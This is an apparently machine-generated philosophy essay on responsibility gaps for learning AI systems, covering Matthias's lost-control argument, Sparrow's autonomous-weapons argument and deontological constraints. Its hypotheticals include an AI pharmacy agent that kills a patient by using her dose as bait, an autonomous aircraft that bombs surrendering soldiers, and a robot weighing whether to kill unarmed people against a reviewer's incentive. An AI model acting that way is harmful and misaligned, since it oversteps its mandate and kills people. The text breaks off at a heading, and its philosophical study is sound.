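# Responsibility gaps and whether AI designers can answer for what learning systems do

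## What a responsibility gap is and why it matters for moral constraints

A responsibility gap exists when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but no person or machine can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, arguing that people lose control over machines that learn. In 2007, Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons, basing his argument on the machines' autonomy. The debate has since spread from weapons to cars, medical software and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. It mainly concerns learned behaviour, which results from training or experience and which nobody wrote as an instruction. The designer of a learning system is the person or company that specifies, trains, tests and releases it.

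In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent to run its pharmacy, where it tracks stock, releases drugs to the wards and guards against theft. Thieves are about to steal the doses that five patients need to survive. The agent diverts them by using a sixth patient's life-saving dose as bait. The five get their medicine, but the sixth patient dies. Nobody told the agent to do this, and its designers neither wrote the behaviour nor wanted it. The agent learned it in training or during its months at the hospital.

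### Accidents, missing culprits and true gaps

It seems that somebody ought to answer for the death, because people built the agent, other people chose to install it, and the dose went missing because the agent was pursuing a goal that they had given it. If lightning had struck the pharmacy and destroyed the dose instead, the death would have been bad luck, and nobody would need to answer for it. The impression that somebody ought to answer is half of what makes a case a responsibility gap, and a critic can challenge that impression by insisting that the death was an accident.

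A responsibility gap also differs from a case in which someone is to blame but investigators cannot identify who. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists what went wrong: software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability, a bad interface, and poor follow-up on accident reports. The investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. But the encyclopedia adds that many of the people involved could have acted differently. Many people were therefore at fault, and the difficulty was dividing the blame among them.

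Better records help with that kind of difficulty. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified audit records that would let investigators trace the causes of an incident among several AI agents, giving them the evidence they need to blame someone. In the pharmacy case, such a record might show that an engineer saw the bait trick during testing and kept quiet, which would make the engineer blameworthy. But if a perfect record showed that everyone took reasonable care, it would confirm the gap, and no further evidence could close it.

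Reports on current systems do not always distinguish a responsibility gap from a lack of rules for dividing blame. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which examines how AI agents behave towards their owners and other people, concludes that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". The candidates it names are the owner, the user who triggered the behaviour and the organisation that deployed the agent. Any of them might be at fault, so the finding may show only that we lack rules for dividing the blame.

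### What "responsible" can mean

Calling someone responsible for the sixth patient's death could mean several things. The weakest claim is causal responsibility, which anything that contributed to the outcome has, even a storm. The agent, its designers, the hospital and the thieves are all causally responsible for the death.

A person is blameworthy for an act or outcome if she is a fitting target of blame for it. Answerability is weaker, since she is answerable if others can fairly demand that she explain and justify what happened. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) bases its account of people who direct AI agents on this distinction. Such a person first owes an answer, and she is open to blame only if she can neither justify what she did nor offer an excuse. One excuse the paper allows is not knowing something that nobody could reasonably have expected her to find out.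 The designers in the pharmacy case might have this excuse, but the patient's family can still fairly ask them what they trained the agent to do and what they tested, even if honest answers would clear them.

Liability is a duty to compensate or to bear a legal penalty, and it can exist without blameworthiness. An insurer may owe the family money although it had nothing to do with the pharmacy. Forward-looking duty concerns what a person must do from now on. Somebody has to retrain the agent or switch it off before it does the same thing again, even if nobody has yet determined who was at fault.

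"Nobody is responsible" is therefore an incomplete claim until we know which of these is missing. In Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments, it is mainly blameworthiness.

### The control and knowledge conditions

Most accounts of moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, share three requirements: a causal connection that gives the person some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. Designers of AI systems usually act freely enough, so the argument for a responsibility gap depends on the other two. The control condition requires that a person had suitable control over what others hold her responsible for. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.

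What a designer should have known changes over time. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, and saw it multiply much faster than he had expected. Worms were then nearly unknown, and the computer scientist Batya Friedman asked whether he had really been negligent. Today nobody would accept the excuse that he had not expected this. By the same reasoning, an excuse open to the first designers of a pharmacy agent may not be open to later designers, who have read about the first.

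Whether a gap exists also depends on how detailed designers' knowledge must be for them to be blameworthy. Designers who know that trained agents sometimes pick up harmful habits foresee that harms of some kind will occur (type foresight), but they may not foresee this particular harm to this patient (token foresight). Gaps will be rare if type foresight is enough for blame, but learned behaviour will regularly produce them if blame requires something closer to token foresight.

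### Four kinds of gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the responsibility gap is at least four connected problems. Its classification is the most widely used, and the last column of the table applies it to the pharmacy.

| Gap | Responsibility at stake | How AI contributes | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | Prediction and control become harder, which gives people legitimate excuses | Everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have predicted the bait trick |
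| Moral accountability | A person's duty to explain her reasons and actions to others | The people who use a system cannot explain its workings | The pharmacist cannot tell the family why the agent chose this patient |
| Public accountability | Public agents' duty to explain their actions to a public forum | Discretion passes to technical experts, often in private firms, whose work the public can hardly scrutinise | A public hospital cannot give an inquiry the reasons for a decision that its supplier's software made |
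| Active responsibility | The duty to promote shared goals and values, including the prevention of harm | Designers and users are not aware of the duty, or lack the means or motive to fulfil it | The engineers measured theft and stock losses and nothing else |

The gaps can open and close separately. A tool that let the pharmacist explain the agent's choice would help with moral accountability but would not change the culpability gap. One gap can also close another. Engineers who looked only at theft figures failed in their active responsibility, and that failure may be the fault that makes them blameworthy, which would close the culpability gap.

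Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and corporations created the culpability gap, through the problem of many hands, long before learning machines existed. On their account, learning adds behaviour that changes as new data arrive and reasoning that even the designers may be unable to follow. This makes the pharmacy a harder case than the Therac-25, whose makers could in principle have found their errors by testing and reading the code.

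Responsibility gaps matter partly because people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims become less likely to receive compensation. People whose resentment has no proper target may become cynical about morality or look for a scapegoat. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds the worry that AI agents could fill the economy with activity for which no entity is responsible.

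Belief in a responsibility gap can also do harm, whether or not the gap is real. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people excuse themselves by blaming the machine, and fears that granting AI systems legal personhood would make the excuse official. Companies clearly benefit from the conclusion that nobody is to blame for what their products learn, so the argument for it should be examined closely, but their interest is not evidence that the conclusion is false.

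### Constraints and the puzzle about them

The number of patients has not mattered so far, but it does when we ask whether the agent's act broke a moral rule, and whose rule it was. Many people would think it wrong for a human pharmacist to take the sixth patient's dose, even to save the other five. The rule she would break is a constraint. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) use the word for moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good and that do not stem from her special relationships to others. Philosophers who believe in such rules are called deontologists. Some treat the rules as absolute, while others allow them to be broken when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

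Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, holds that a moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it prohibits agents from doing one act of that type even to prevent two or more others from each doing a morally comparable one. Without the words "morally comparable", the definition would wrongly attribute a constraint to utilitarianism, the view that one must always produce the greatest total welfare. Utilitarianism can forbid an agent to fall short of the maximum even to stop two others from falling short, but only where her shortfall would reduce total welfare by more than both of theirs combined. Her act is then not morally comparable to theirs, so utilitarianism contains no constraint.

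Philosophers usually call constraints agent-relative, because the aim that a constraint gives a person cannot be stated without referring to that person. "Do not steal medicine yourself" gives the pharmacist an aim about her conduct and the porter an aim about his, whereas "Let there be as few thefts of medicine as possible" gives everybody the same aim. Portmore distinguishes two ways to build agent-relativity into a theory. Robert Nozick's side-constraints limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any end. The alternative, which Portmore defends, gives each agent the end of minimising her own violations and ranks it above the end of minimising everyone's. Her other legitimate ends may then, at least in principle, affect what she is permitted to do.

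Moral constraints raise a puzzle. If taking a patient's life-saving dose is bad enough for morality to forbid it, then five such acts are presumably worse than one, and we might expect morality to permit one such act to prevent five. Nozick called this kind of view, which counts rights violations among the bad things everyone should minimise, a "utilitarianism of rights", a label that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* also uses. A constraint still forbids the one act, and so appears to require more of what it condemns. The common reply is that constraints give each agent a reason not to kill, but no reason to minimise killing in general. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) points out that this reply offers no guidance to someone who must kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, in Philosophy News,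 objects that a believer in purely agent-relative constraints could cheer on a would-be killer, when surely she should not want him to kill either.

### Relocation, and how a gap threatens it

A moral constraint needs an agent to bind. Woollard observes in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* that rain and lightning do harm without infringing any constraint, since constraints protect us against the behaviour of agents. On the traditional view, self-driving cars are not moral agents, meaning beings that can have moral obligations, and the pharmacy system would not be one either. Yet it is hard to accept that constraints therefore don't apply to what these systems do. Woollard imagines a self-driving car rushing a passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian lies trapped. If the car stops, the passenger will die of his injuries; if it drives on, it will kill the pedestrian.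 Most of us think it should stop, and we would not want cars on the road that operated without such a limit.

Relocation is the proposal that constraints on what an AI does are really constraints on the people who design it. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* discusses a version of this idea from Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves. They hold that robots are not agents, but they find it difficult to see how building and deploying a machine that will kill Agatha is less wrong than killing her oneself. Woollard's example of a skidding car suggests something similar. A driver who is too frightened to swerve as his car skids towards a pedestrian still counts as doing harm, because we treat the car as an extension of his body.

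Designers can also give their systems written constraints. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", whose Article IX forbids breaking a moral constraint even to prevent similar or greater violations by others. An agent that followed it would leave the sixth patient's dose alone. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that deontological morality looks like an attractive target for AI safety work, partly because it is popular and relatively easy for engineers to work with.

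Moving the constraint from the machine to its designers does not settle what they must aim for. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (2025) rejects the simplest answer, which it calls the Reduction to Acts Thesis: designers should program a machine to do whatever a human ought to do in its place. The paper rejects it partly because people can know in advance how such a system will behave. The pharmacy's designers did not know this, so that argument gives them little help. It is also unclear whom the constraint should bind. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem, since an artificial agent may be standing in for its individual user, or for the designers, distributors or regulators behind it.

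A responsibility gap poses a deeper problem for relocation. When a programmer deliberately builds a machine to kill Agatha, the programmer's intention is clearly connected to Agatha's death. Woollard remarks that Talbot, Jenkins and Purves concentrate on deliberate programming, and that it is unclear what they would say about a failure to program a machine not to violate rights. The pharmacy case is closer to such a failure. Its designers did not intend or foresee that the dose would be taken, and perhaps could not have prevented it. If they are therefore not responsible, the constraint seems to have moved to people who did not break it. The machine is not a moral agent, so it did not break the constraint either, and the sixth patient's protection would then have bound nobody.

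That inference may be too quick, because a person can be blameless and still be bound by the rule. Suppose a nurse injects a patient with poison from a bottle that the manufacturer mislabelled. She has a complete excuse, but she has still killed him. In the terms that Portmore borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson, she has infringed the constraint against killing, since she did an act of the forbidden type. Whether she also violated it depends on whether she acted wrongly, and an excuse does not by itself show that she did not. If the designers are related to the sixth patient as the nurse is to hers, relocation can survive the gap, because the constraint applied to them and they infringed it blamelessly. Their lack of knowledge would not be enough to defeat relocation. They would also need to have had so little control over the agent that taking the dose was not something they did at all, even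 through a machine.

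## Matthias's argument from lost control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that the makers and operators of learning machines lose control over them, and that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. Some of the most important steps in the nine-page paper take up only a sentence or a footnote.

Matthias follows the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in holding that a person is responsible only if she had control "in a suitable sense" over her behaviour and its consequences. He takes this to mean that she knew the particular facts surrounding her action and could freely choose among alternatives in light of them. This makes the knowledge condition part of the control condition. It also sets a high standard, since knowing "the particular facts" sounds closer to token foresight than to type foresight.

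### How an operating manual transfers responsibility

Matthias thinks we know whom to hold responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manufacturer writes an operating manual describing what the machine will do in normal use. An operator who has the manual can predict the machine's behavior and use it as she decides, so control passes from the manufacturer to her. By running the machine as the manual directs, she also signals that she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual because of a flaw in its construction, the manufacturer is responsible instead. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* gives the example of a car. We normally hold the driver responsible, but the manufacturer may be at fault if the brakes fail because a factory worker installed them badly.

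The manual can be common knowledge instead of a document. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so someone who burns down his house while using one properly is fully responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

Matthias also describes a case in which nobody is responsible. A NASA technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to be responsible. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance. Matthias therefore accepts that nobody is responsible for some losses and that we can live with this, so he has to explain why losses caused by learning machines are different.

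### How the programmer loses control

In conventional programming, the programmer writes every instruction and can inspect the machine's memory at any time. Any error is therefore hers, and she can find and fix it. Matthias describes how newer techniques gradually take this control away from her.

Programmers lose only a little control with symbolic systems, such as the expert systems that diagnose engine faults. The programmer supplies facts and rules, and the system searches them for conclusions in an order she may not know. Matthias does not think this loss is serious, because she can still read the rules and correct a bad one.

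The trainers of an artificial neural network present examples, and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. What the network has learned is spread across these weights, not written as rules that someone could read. The trainers can test the network on new inputs, but they cannot look up what it has learned or, more importantly for Matthias, what it has not learned.

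Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives, also makes testing less reliable. According to Matthias, such a system learns in the environment where it operates, so there is no finished version to test, and earlier test results may no longer hold.

A genetic algorithm starts with a large population of random candidate solutions, removes the failures and recombines the successes. For a route through a maze, each candidate is a string of left and right turns, and the designer at least decides what the symbols mean. In genetic programming the candidates are themselves programs, and the designer ends up with code that no person wrote. An autonomous agent, such as a web crawler or a space vehicle, also acts where its designer cannot see it, and she may hear of a fault long after she could have done anything about it.

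Matthias presents these changes as one steady process in which control moves from the designer to the machine and its environment. But the designer loses several different things: a readable program, stable behaviour, authorship of the code and the chance to intervene. A designer who cannot read a network may still be able to test it, limit what it can reach or switch it off. Matthias does not say how much control a person must lose before it becomes unfair to blame her.

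### Why error is a feature of reinforcement learning

We usually assume that a properly built machine works without errors, so that every error is somebody's mistake. Matthias thinks reinforcement learning makes this assumption false. His example is a ninety-floor office tower with sixteen elevators. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the control system should learn to leave idle cars waiting there, and afterwards it should unlearn the habit. It can only learn what works by trial and error. Even if its designers can prove that it will eventually perform as well as possible, it will make errors on the way. The designers cannot remove these errors without stopping the learning, so Matthias calls them a feature of the system rather than a product flaw.

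This is right about learning by trial and error, but it doesn't follow that the errors must happen to real passengers. Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, the 1999 survey that Matthias cites for his account, distinguish online learning, in which a system learns from experience in its working environment, from offline learning, in which it explores a simulation. They warn that online exploration can be dangerous or expensive, and say that practical considerations favour simulation. In one of their examples, a mobile robot learned to avoid collisions. With its original human-written rules, it reached its goal in time and without hitting anything in 70 percent of attempts. After fifty rounds of simulated evolution, it did so in 93.5 percent.

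Crites and Barto worked in the same way in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained elevator controllers for a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. The controllers chose their actions partly at random, and the researchers gradually reduced the randomness over 60,000 hours of simulated operation. A controller trained like this makes most of its exploratory mistakes before it carries passengers.

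Matthias could fairly reply that no simulation will include next month's conference, and that a system that stops learning will serve the building worse. However, Moriarty and colleagues describe a compromise in which a robot keeps testing new strategies in an internal simulation while it works, and adopts the ones that succeed there. The simulation may be wrong, but designers still have a good deal of choice about where a system explores, which makes its errors seem less beyond their control.

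### The argument in six steps

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had suitable control over it.
2. A person has suitable control over a machine's behaviour only if she can predict that behaviour and act on the prediction.
3. A machine that learns in operation changes the rules by which it acts, under the influence of its surroundings, so that neither its maker nor its operator can predict some of the specific things it does.
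4. Therefore nobody has suitable control over those things, and it is unfair to hold anybody responsible for them.
5. Society needs such machines for tasks that simpler ones cannot do, and will not give them up.
6. Therefore there will be a growing class of harms for which our traditional ideas of responsibility supply no responsible person.

In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) reconstruct the argument similarly, but they have Matthias infer that nobody can exert "full control" over the chain of causes. He needs only the weaker claim that nobody has enough control to be responsible. Responsibility can't require full control, because people are responsible for candles they light without fully controlling them.

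In the abstract, Matthias says that the manufacturer is "in principle" unable to predict what the machine will do, but later he says only that it will typically be impossible to predict how the environment will influence it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) attributes the stronger claim to him and classes him as a fatalist, someone who thinks the gap is irresolvable. The fatalist label seems wrong to me, because he says that *traditional* concepts cannot bridge the gap and ends by urging society to find a way of dealing with it in moral practice and legislation.

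### The Mars vehicle and the elevator

Matthias then changes his Mars example so that the vehicle learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the terrain and an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When it reaches similar-looking ground, it uses the estimate to decide whether to drive around it. One day it falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that his algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the decision that led to the fall drew on experience the vehicle had gathered after landing.

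Both Mars vehicles end up in a hole and nobody is responsible, but only the second case is supposed to reveal a problem. The difference seems to be that the second vehicle's learning software chose the route, while the first accident came from bad visibility and slow signals. Perhaps the software's choice creates an impression that someone should answer for the loss, but the impression is faint when only a vehicle is lost, and insurance would handle both losses equally well. Matthias's stronger point is that a society can accept a few accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he fears for its moral and legal rules if the same excuse covers more and more of what its machines do.

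The programmer's defence also depends on the assumption that similar terrain produces similar images. The programmer made that assumption, and it fails if a shadowed hole looks like flat ground. Whether he was careless to make it depends on his conduct before the launch, not on the vehicle's later experience.

In the elevator case, a learning system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer replies that the system had adjusted its own parameters to the traffic in the building, so nobody could have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias accepts the reply and concludes that holding the manufacturer responsible for this specific behaviour would be unjust.

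Matthias treats "predicted" and "averted" almost as one idea, but in his elevator example a manufacturer could avert a bad outcome without predicting it. The elevator minimises overall waiting time, and a system with that goal may leave one person stranded if this saves enough time for everyone else. Crites and Barto chose to minimise the sum of the *squared* waiting times instead, partly because this encourages fair service. A half-hour wait adds as much to total waiting time as thirty one-minute waits, but when the times are squared it counts as much as nine hundred. They also imposed rules that learning could not change, such as that a car may not pass a floor where a passenger wants to get off. A manufacturer could add a rule that sends a car to any call older than five minutes, which would avert nearly all half-hour waits.

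This is a serious problem for the argument's second step, which makes control depend on prediction. People often control a process by limiting its results, as when a thermostat limits a room's temperature without anyone having forecast it. The argument needs cases in which designers could neither predict the harm nor rule it out with such a limit. There may be many of these, especially where a system's tasks are open-ended, but the elevator isn't a good example.

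Matthias also gives two shorter examples. One is a program for recognising lung cancer cells, which Zhou and colleagues described in *Lung cancer cell identification based on artificial neural network ensembles* (2002). Its makers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. But this excuse rests on a known and deliberately chosen risk, which is almost the opposite of unpredictability. The other example is a robot pet, an imagined successor to Sony's AIBO, which learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. Matthias leaves open whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible.

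### Four weak points

Matthias says in his first footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. The control requirement is plausible for blame, but much less so for liability. Marino and Tamburrini object that he stretches the requirement too far, noting that courts have long dealt with damage for which nobody is clearly blameworthy. So the abstract's claim that the manufacturer also cannot be "liable" does not follow.

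The elevator's manufacturer is also still answerable by Matthias's own definition. He says that calling someone responsible can mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. The manufacturer can explain its own, even if it cannot explain why the cars ignored floor 34 that morning.

In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* elevators of this type if it did not properly advertise their dangers in the operating manual. He calls this a different point, and in a sense it is, since selling the elevator is different from stranding the executive. But a manufacturer can only warn of dangers it knows about, so he is assuming that it can foresee the type of harm, if not the particular instance, and that this is enough to make it responsible for something. Ordinary manuals are no more specific. People can understand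 the dangers of candles without knowing which curtain will catch fire. If a general warning is enough to transfer responsibility for candles, we need a reason why a warning about learned behaviour could not do the same.

Matthias considers general knowledge of this kind, also in a footnote. He says we might know that 97 percent of elevators operate within one percent of their best performance, but that this does not guarantee against errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. The demand for a guarantee is too strong. A brake manufacturer also has only a failure rate, and we still hold it responsible if it sells brakes that fail too often.

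Marino and Tamburrini give a better reason for distrusting statistics. A branch of learning theory they discuss can sometimes show that a system will very probably come very close to the right behaviour. Such a proof limits how often the system goes wrong, but not how disastrous the rare failures will be. In one elevator test, for example, Crites and Barto found that fewer than one passenger in a thousand waited longer than a minute. When they added passengers travelling up, whom the controllers had not encountered in training, the share rose to about 1.5 percent, and when they doubled the upward traffic it rose to about 2.5 percent. We cannot learn from any of these figures whether anybody waited half an hour. Matthias would have done better to point out that a designer can have good statistical reason to expect some failures without knowing how bad they will be.

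The remaining weak point is the claim that we cannot do without these machines. Matthias calls giving them up unrealistic, and says that leaving tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis undone seems unacceptable to most citizens. His argument depends on this claim, because if designers and buyers could choose something safer, choosing the learning machine would be fully under their control, and we could ask them to answer for that choice. Matthias relies on the claim when, after conceding the point about warnings, he adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

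For elevators, at least, there was an alternative to a learning controller. In the simulation with downward traffic only, the average wait was 14.7 seconds with Crites and Barto's best learning controller and 16.8 seconds with a simple fixed rule that gave priority to the highest floor with people waiting. Whole journeys took about seven seconds longer under the fixed rule, but an office tower could tolerate these delays. Planetary exploration may require machines that learn, so the claim that learning is necessary has to be defended for each task.

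In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) objects to the claim more generally. Engineers, funders, regulators and the public all influence which technologies exist, and nothing forces them to choose machines that nobody can control. She adds that even if they do, accepting that nobody will be responsible for those machines is a separate decision. This second point is convincing for answerability and liability, which a society can assign by agreement, but less convincing for blameworthiness, because blaming someone unfairly is still unfair if society has agreed to do it.

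### What the argument shows about the pharmacy

If its premises hold, the argument shows that no human is blameworthy for specific behaviour that a machine learned in operation and that nobody could predict or prevent. People may still be answerable for that behaviour or liable for the damage, and they may be blameworthy for an earlier act, such as releasing the machine without a warning. Critics of responsibility gaps address whether taking a known risk is itself enough for blame. Whether current AI systems fit Matthias's description is an empirical question.

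The pharmacy case is the kind Matthias has in mind if the agent learned to use a patient's dose as bait while working at the hospital, from months of dealing with local thieves. The designers' tests could not have revealed a habit that did not yet exist, the manual did not cover it, and the hospital had no reason to expect it. Matthias's argument is weaker if the agent formed the habit in training, because the designers then had a fixed system to test, and a test with thieves and too few doses might have exposed the trick. Their excuse would be that nobody could have been expected to think of that test.

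On either version, the designers might have prevented the death without foreseeing it. A fixed rule against using a dose reserved for one patient for any other purpose would have protected the sixth patient, whatever the agent had learned about thieves. If the designers could have built in such a rule, they had more control than Matthias claims. If the agent would have found a way around every rule they could write, his conclusion holds.

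Matthias goes further in his conclusion and says that the erroneous behaviour of learning machines "must be attributed to the machine itself". This may be the most important sentence in the paper for the constraint against taking the sixth patient's dose, since it suggests that the designers did not do the act at all, even blamelessly. But he argues only that they could not predict or control it, and the nurse with the mislabelled bottle could not have predicted her patient's death either. He also sets aside whether machines are really intelligent, because he holds that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship, so he does not explain what would make taking the dose the agent's own act.

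## Sparrow's argument from machine autonomy

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) builds his argument on the idea that an act can be the machine's own, which Matthias only suggests. He asks who would be responsible if a weapon decided for itself to commit a war crime. He answers that for one kind of machine nobody would be, and that armies should therefore not use it.

In Sparrow's example, a military aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. The machine does this knowingly and for reasons, not because it mistook them for a threat or received confusing orders. Perhaps it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing will frighten the soldiers who see it, or it wants revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot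 who did this would face a war crimes charge. Here, the candidates for trial are the programmer, the officer who sent the aircraft out and the aircraft itself.

For Sparrow, an agent is autonomous if its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends. A fully autonomous agent has also in some way chosen those ends. Sparrow holds that nobody else can be responsible for what such an agent does, because the agent is the author of its acts. In a footnote he calls this an oversimplification, since other people can share responsibility if they helped the agent or created the circumstances in which it acted. This is a large concession, because an officer who sends an armed machine into battle has done much to create the circumstances in which it acts.

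Sparrow does not claim that the weapons of 2007 were autonomous in this sense. Most could only find their own way to a target, and he thinks they raised no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. He also does not expect human approval of each attack to solve the problem for long, because air combat may come to leave too little time for a person to decide, and an enemy can attack the radio link between the weapon and its supervisor.

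### The programmer and the parents

The programmers are responsible if the bombing results from their negligence, but Sparrow gives two reasons why they might not have been negligent. The first is that the makers may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, so the people who send it into battle anyway accept the risk. Such a warning resembles Matthias's operating manual, and it moves responsibility to the military without removing it. It also covers only the fault it discloses, so a warning that the aircraft sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks does not cover a decision to bomb prisoners.

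The other reason, which he considers more important, is that an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. If it learns from experience, its decisions may owe more to that experience than to its original programming. Its autonomy then breaks the connection between the programmers and the result. Holding the programmers responsible would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

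The comparison is weaker than it looks. Manufacturers test a weapon in thousands of simulated battles, pick the best of many versions and arm it, which parents do not do with a child. Parents also have to let their child go eventually, because he is entitled to a life of his own, whereas a manufacturer can keep a weapon in the laboratory. The most important difference is that grown children take over responsibility for themselves, which is a large part of why we stop blaming their parents. On Sparrow's own view the aircraft cannot take over responsibility, so his comparison relies on a feature that the aircraft lacks.

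Parents of young children are a closer comparison. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) discuss the case of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed in 1993. They argue that if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, nobody was fully morally responsible for his death. Simpson and Müller accept a responsibility gap here even though they criticize the argument about weapons. But the makers of a weapon, unlike the parents, have trained it for a dangerous task and given it the means to carry out that task.

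### Why autonomy is more than unpredictability

If the programmers are not responsible, the obvious candidate is the officer. We already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, because they accepted that risk when they gave the order to fire. Sparrow agrees that the same reasoning would apply to an autonomous weapon if its autonomy meant only that we could not fully predict what it would do.

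Sparrow argues that a weapon's autonomy is more than unpredictability. Armies want "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably than ordinary ones. If autonomy were simply unpredictability, a weapon would become less reliable as it became more autonomous, which is the opposite of what its makers promise. He says a machine is autonomous when its orders influence its actions without determining them. If the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer who gave the orders is not responsible for the deaths that follow.

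The main difference from Matthias is that, for Sparrow, even a very reliable machine can create a gap. In Matthias's argument the excuse is ignorance, so better testing would weaken that excuse. Sparrow imagines an army that sends a child to assassinate someone. The child may be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height, but unlike the bomb, the child could decide otherwise.

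Sparrow admits that this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious", since explaining it would require a theory of free will. His argument also partly overlaps with Matthias's, because he clears the programmers partly on the ground that they could neither control nor predict the outcome. If autonomy alone breaks the connection, their inability to predict should not matter.

The bombing example has a related problem. Sparrow says in another footnote that the aircraft need not represent its reasons as a person would. Those reasons may be an observer's interpretation of a calculation that weighs factors such as friendly losses and enemy morale, and the aircraft's makers may have programmed it to consider those factors. But if they programmed it to damage enemy morale and gave no weight to surrender, the bombing served their goals and revealed their omission. The killing would be the machine's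 own act, in the sense the argument requires, only if the machine had formed or revised its goals itself.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) later conceded much of this. He calls the responsibility argument controversial and suspects that it depends on a richer notion of autonomy than his new paper assumes. Some weapons then in development seemed likely to have no agency and simply carry out the intentions of the officers who used them. He still wants a ban, but he now argues for it mainly on grounds of respect. Many people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats the victim like vermin, and he argues that this shared understanding helps determine what respect for an enemy requires. That argument can succeed even if the officer is fully responsible for every death.

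### Punishment and suffering

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft. Sparrow says that holding someone morally responsible means treating her as a proper object of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. We must at least be able to imagine what punishing her would be, even if we cannot catch her.

Sparrow does not think an army could punish a machine by docking its wages, restraining it, sending shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it, unless the machine suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. If a victim's relative asked whether the machine had been punished enough, pointing out that its gears needed oil could not satisfy her. For the treatment to count as punishment, we would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine if we learned it was innocent.

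A machine that met this condition would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a human soldier. That would remove one of the main reasons armies have for building such machines. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet the condition, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that military machines will not meet it in the foreseeable future.

*Punishing Robots* objects that, of the four usual purposes of punishment, only retribution requires suffering. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off, rehabilitate it by retraining it, and deter it by threatening its goals. For example, suppose a robot wants a human reviewer to declare its mission a success. Its orders are to clear a house of armed opponents, and if any unarmed person dies, there is a 90 percent chance that the reviewer will declare the mission a failure. Killing an unarmed person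 would leave the robot at most a 10 percent chance of success, so it will kill one only if its chance would be even lower otherwise. Retribution aims to make wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, so it is impossible against a machine that feels nothing, but the paper doubts that retribution is worth much by itself.

This is a good reply if we hold someone responsible in order to prevent further crimes. But the robot in the house responds to an incentive that somebody wrote into its orders, and that does not make it a fitting target of blame. The proposal also assumes that commanders can set the robot's goals and that it will keep them. If so, commanders have a good deal of control over what it does, and it is harder to clear them of responsibility. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* is more ambitious, and proposes that engineers build military robots that respond to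 moral considerations and to human blame. Whether such a machine would be a moral agent and whether it could suffer are separate questions.

### Child soldiers and the middle region

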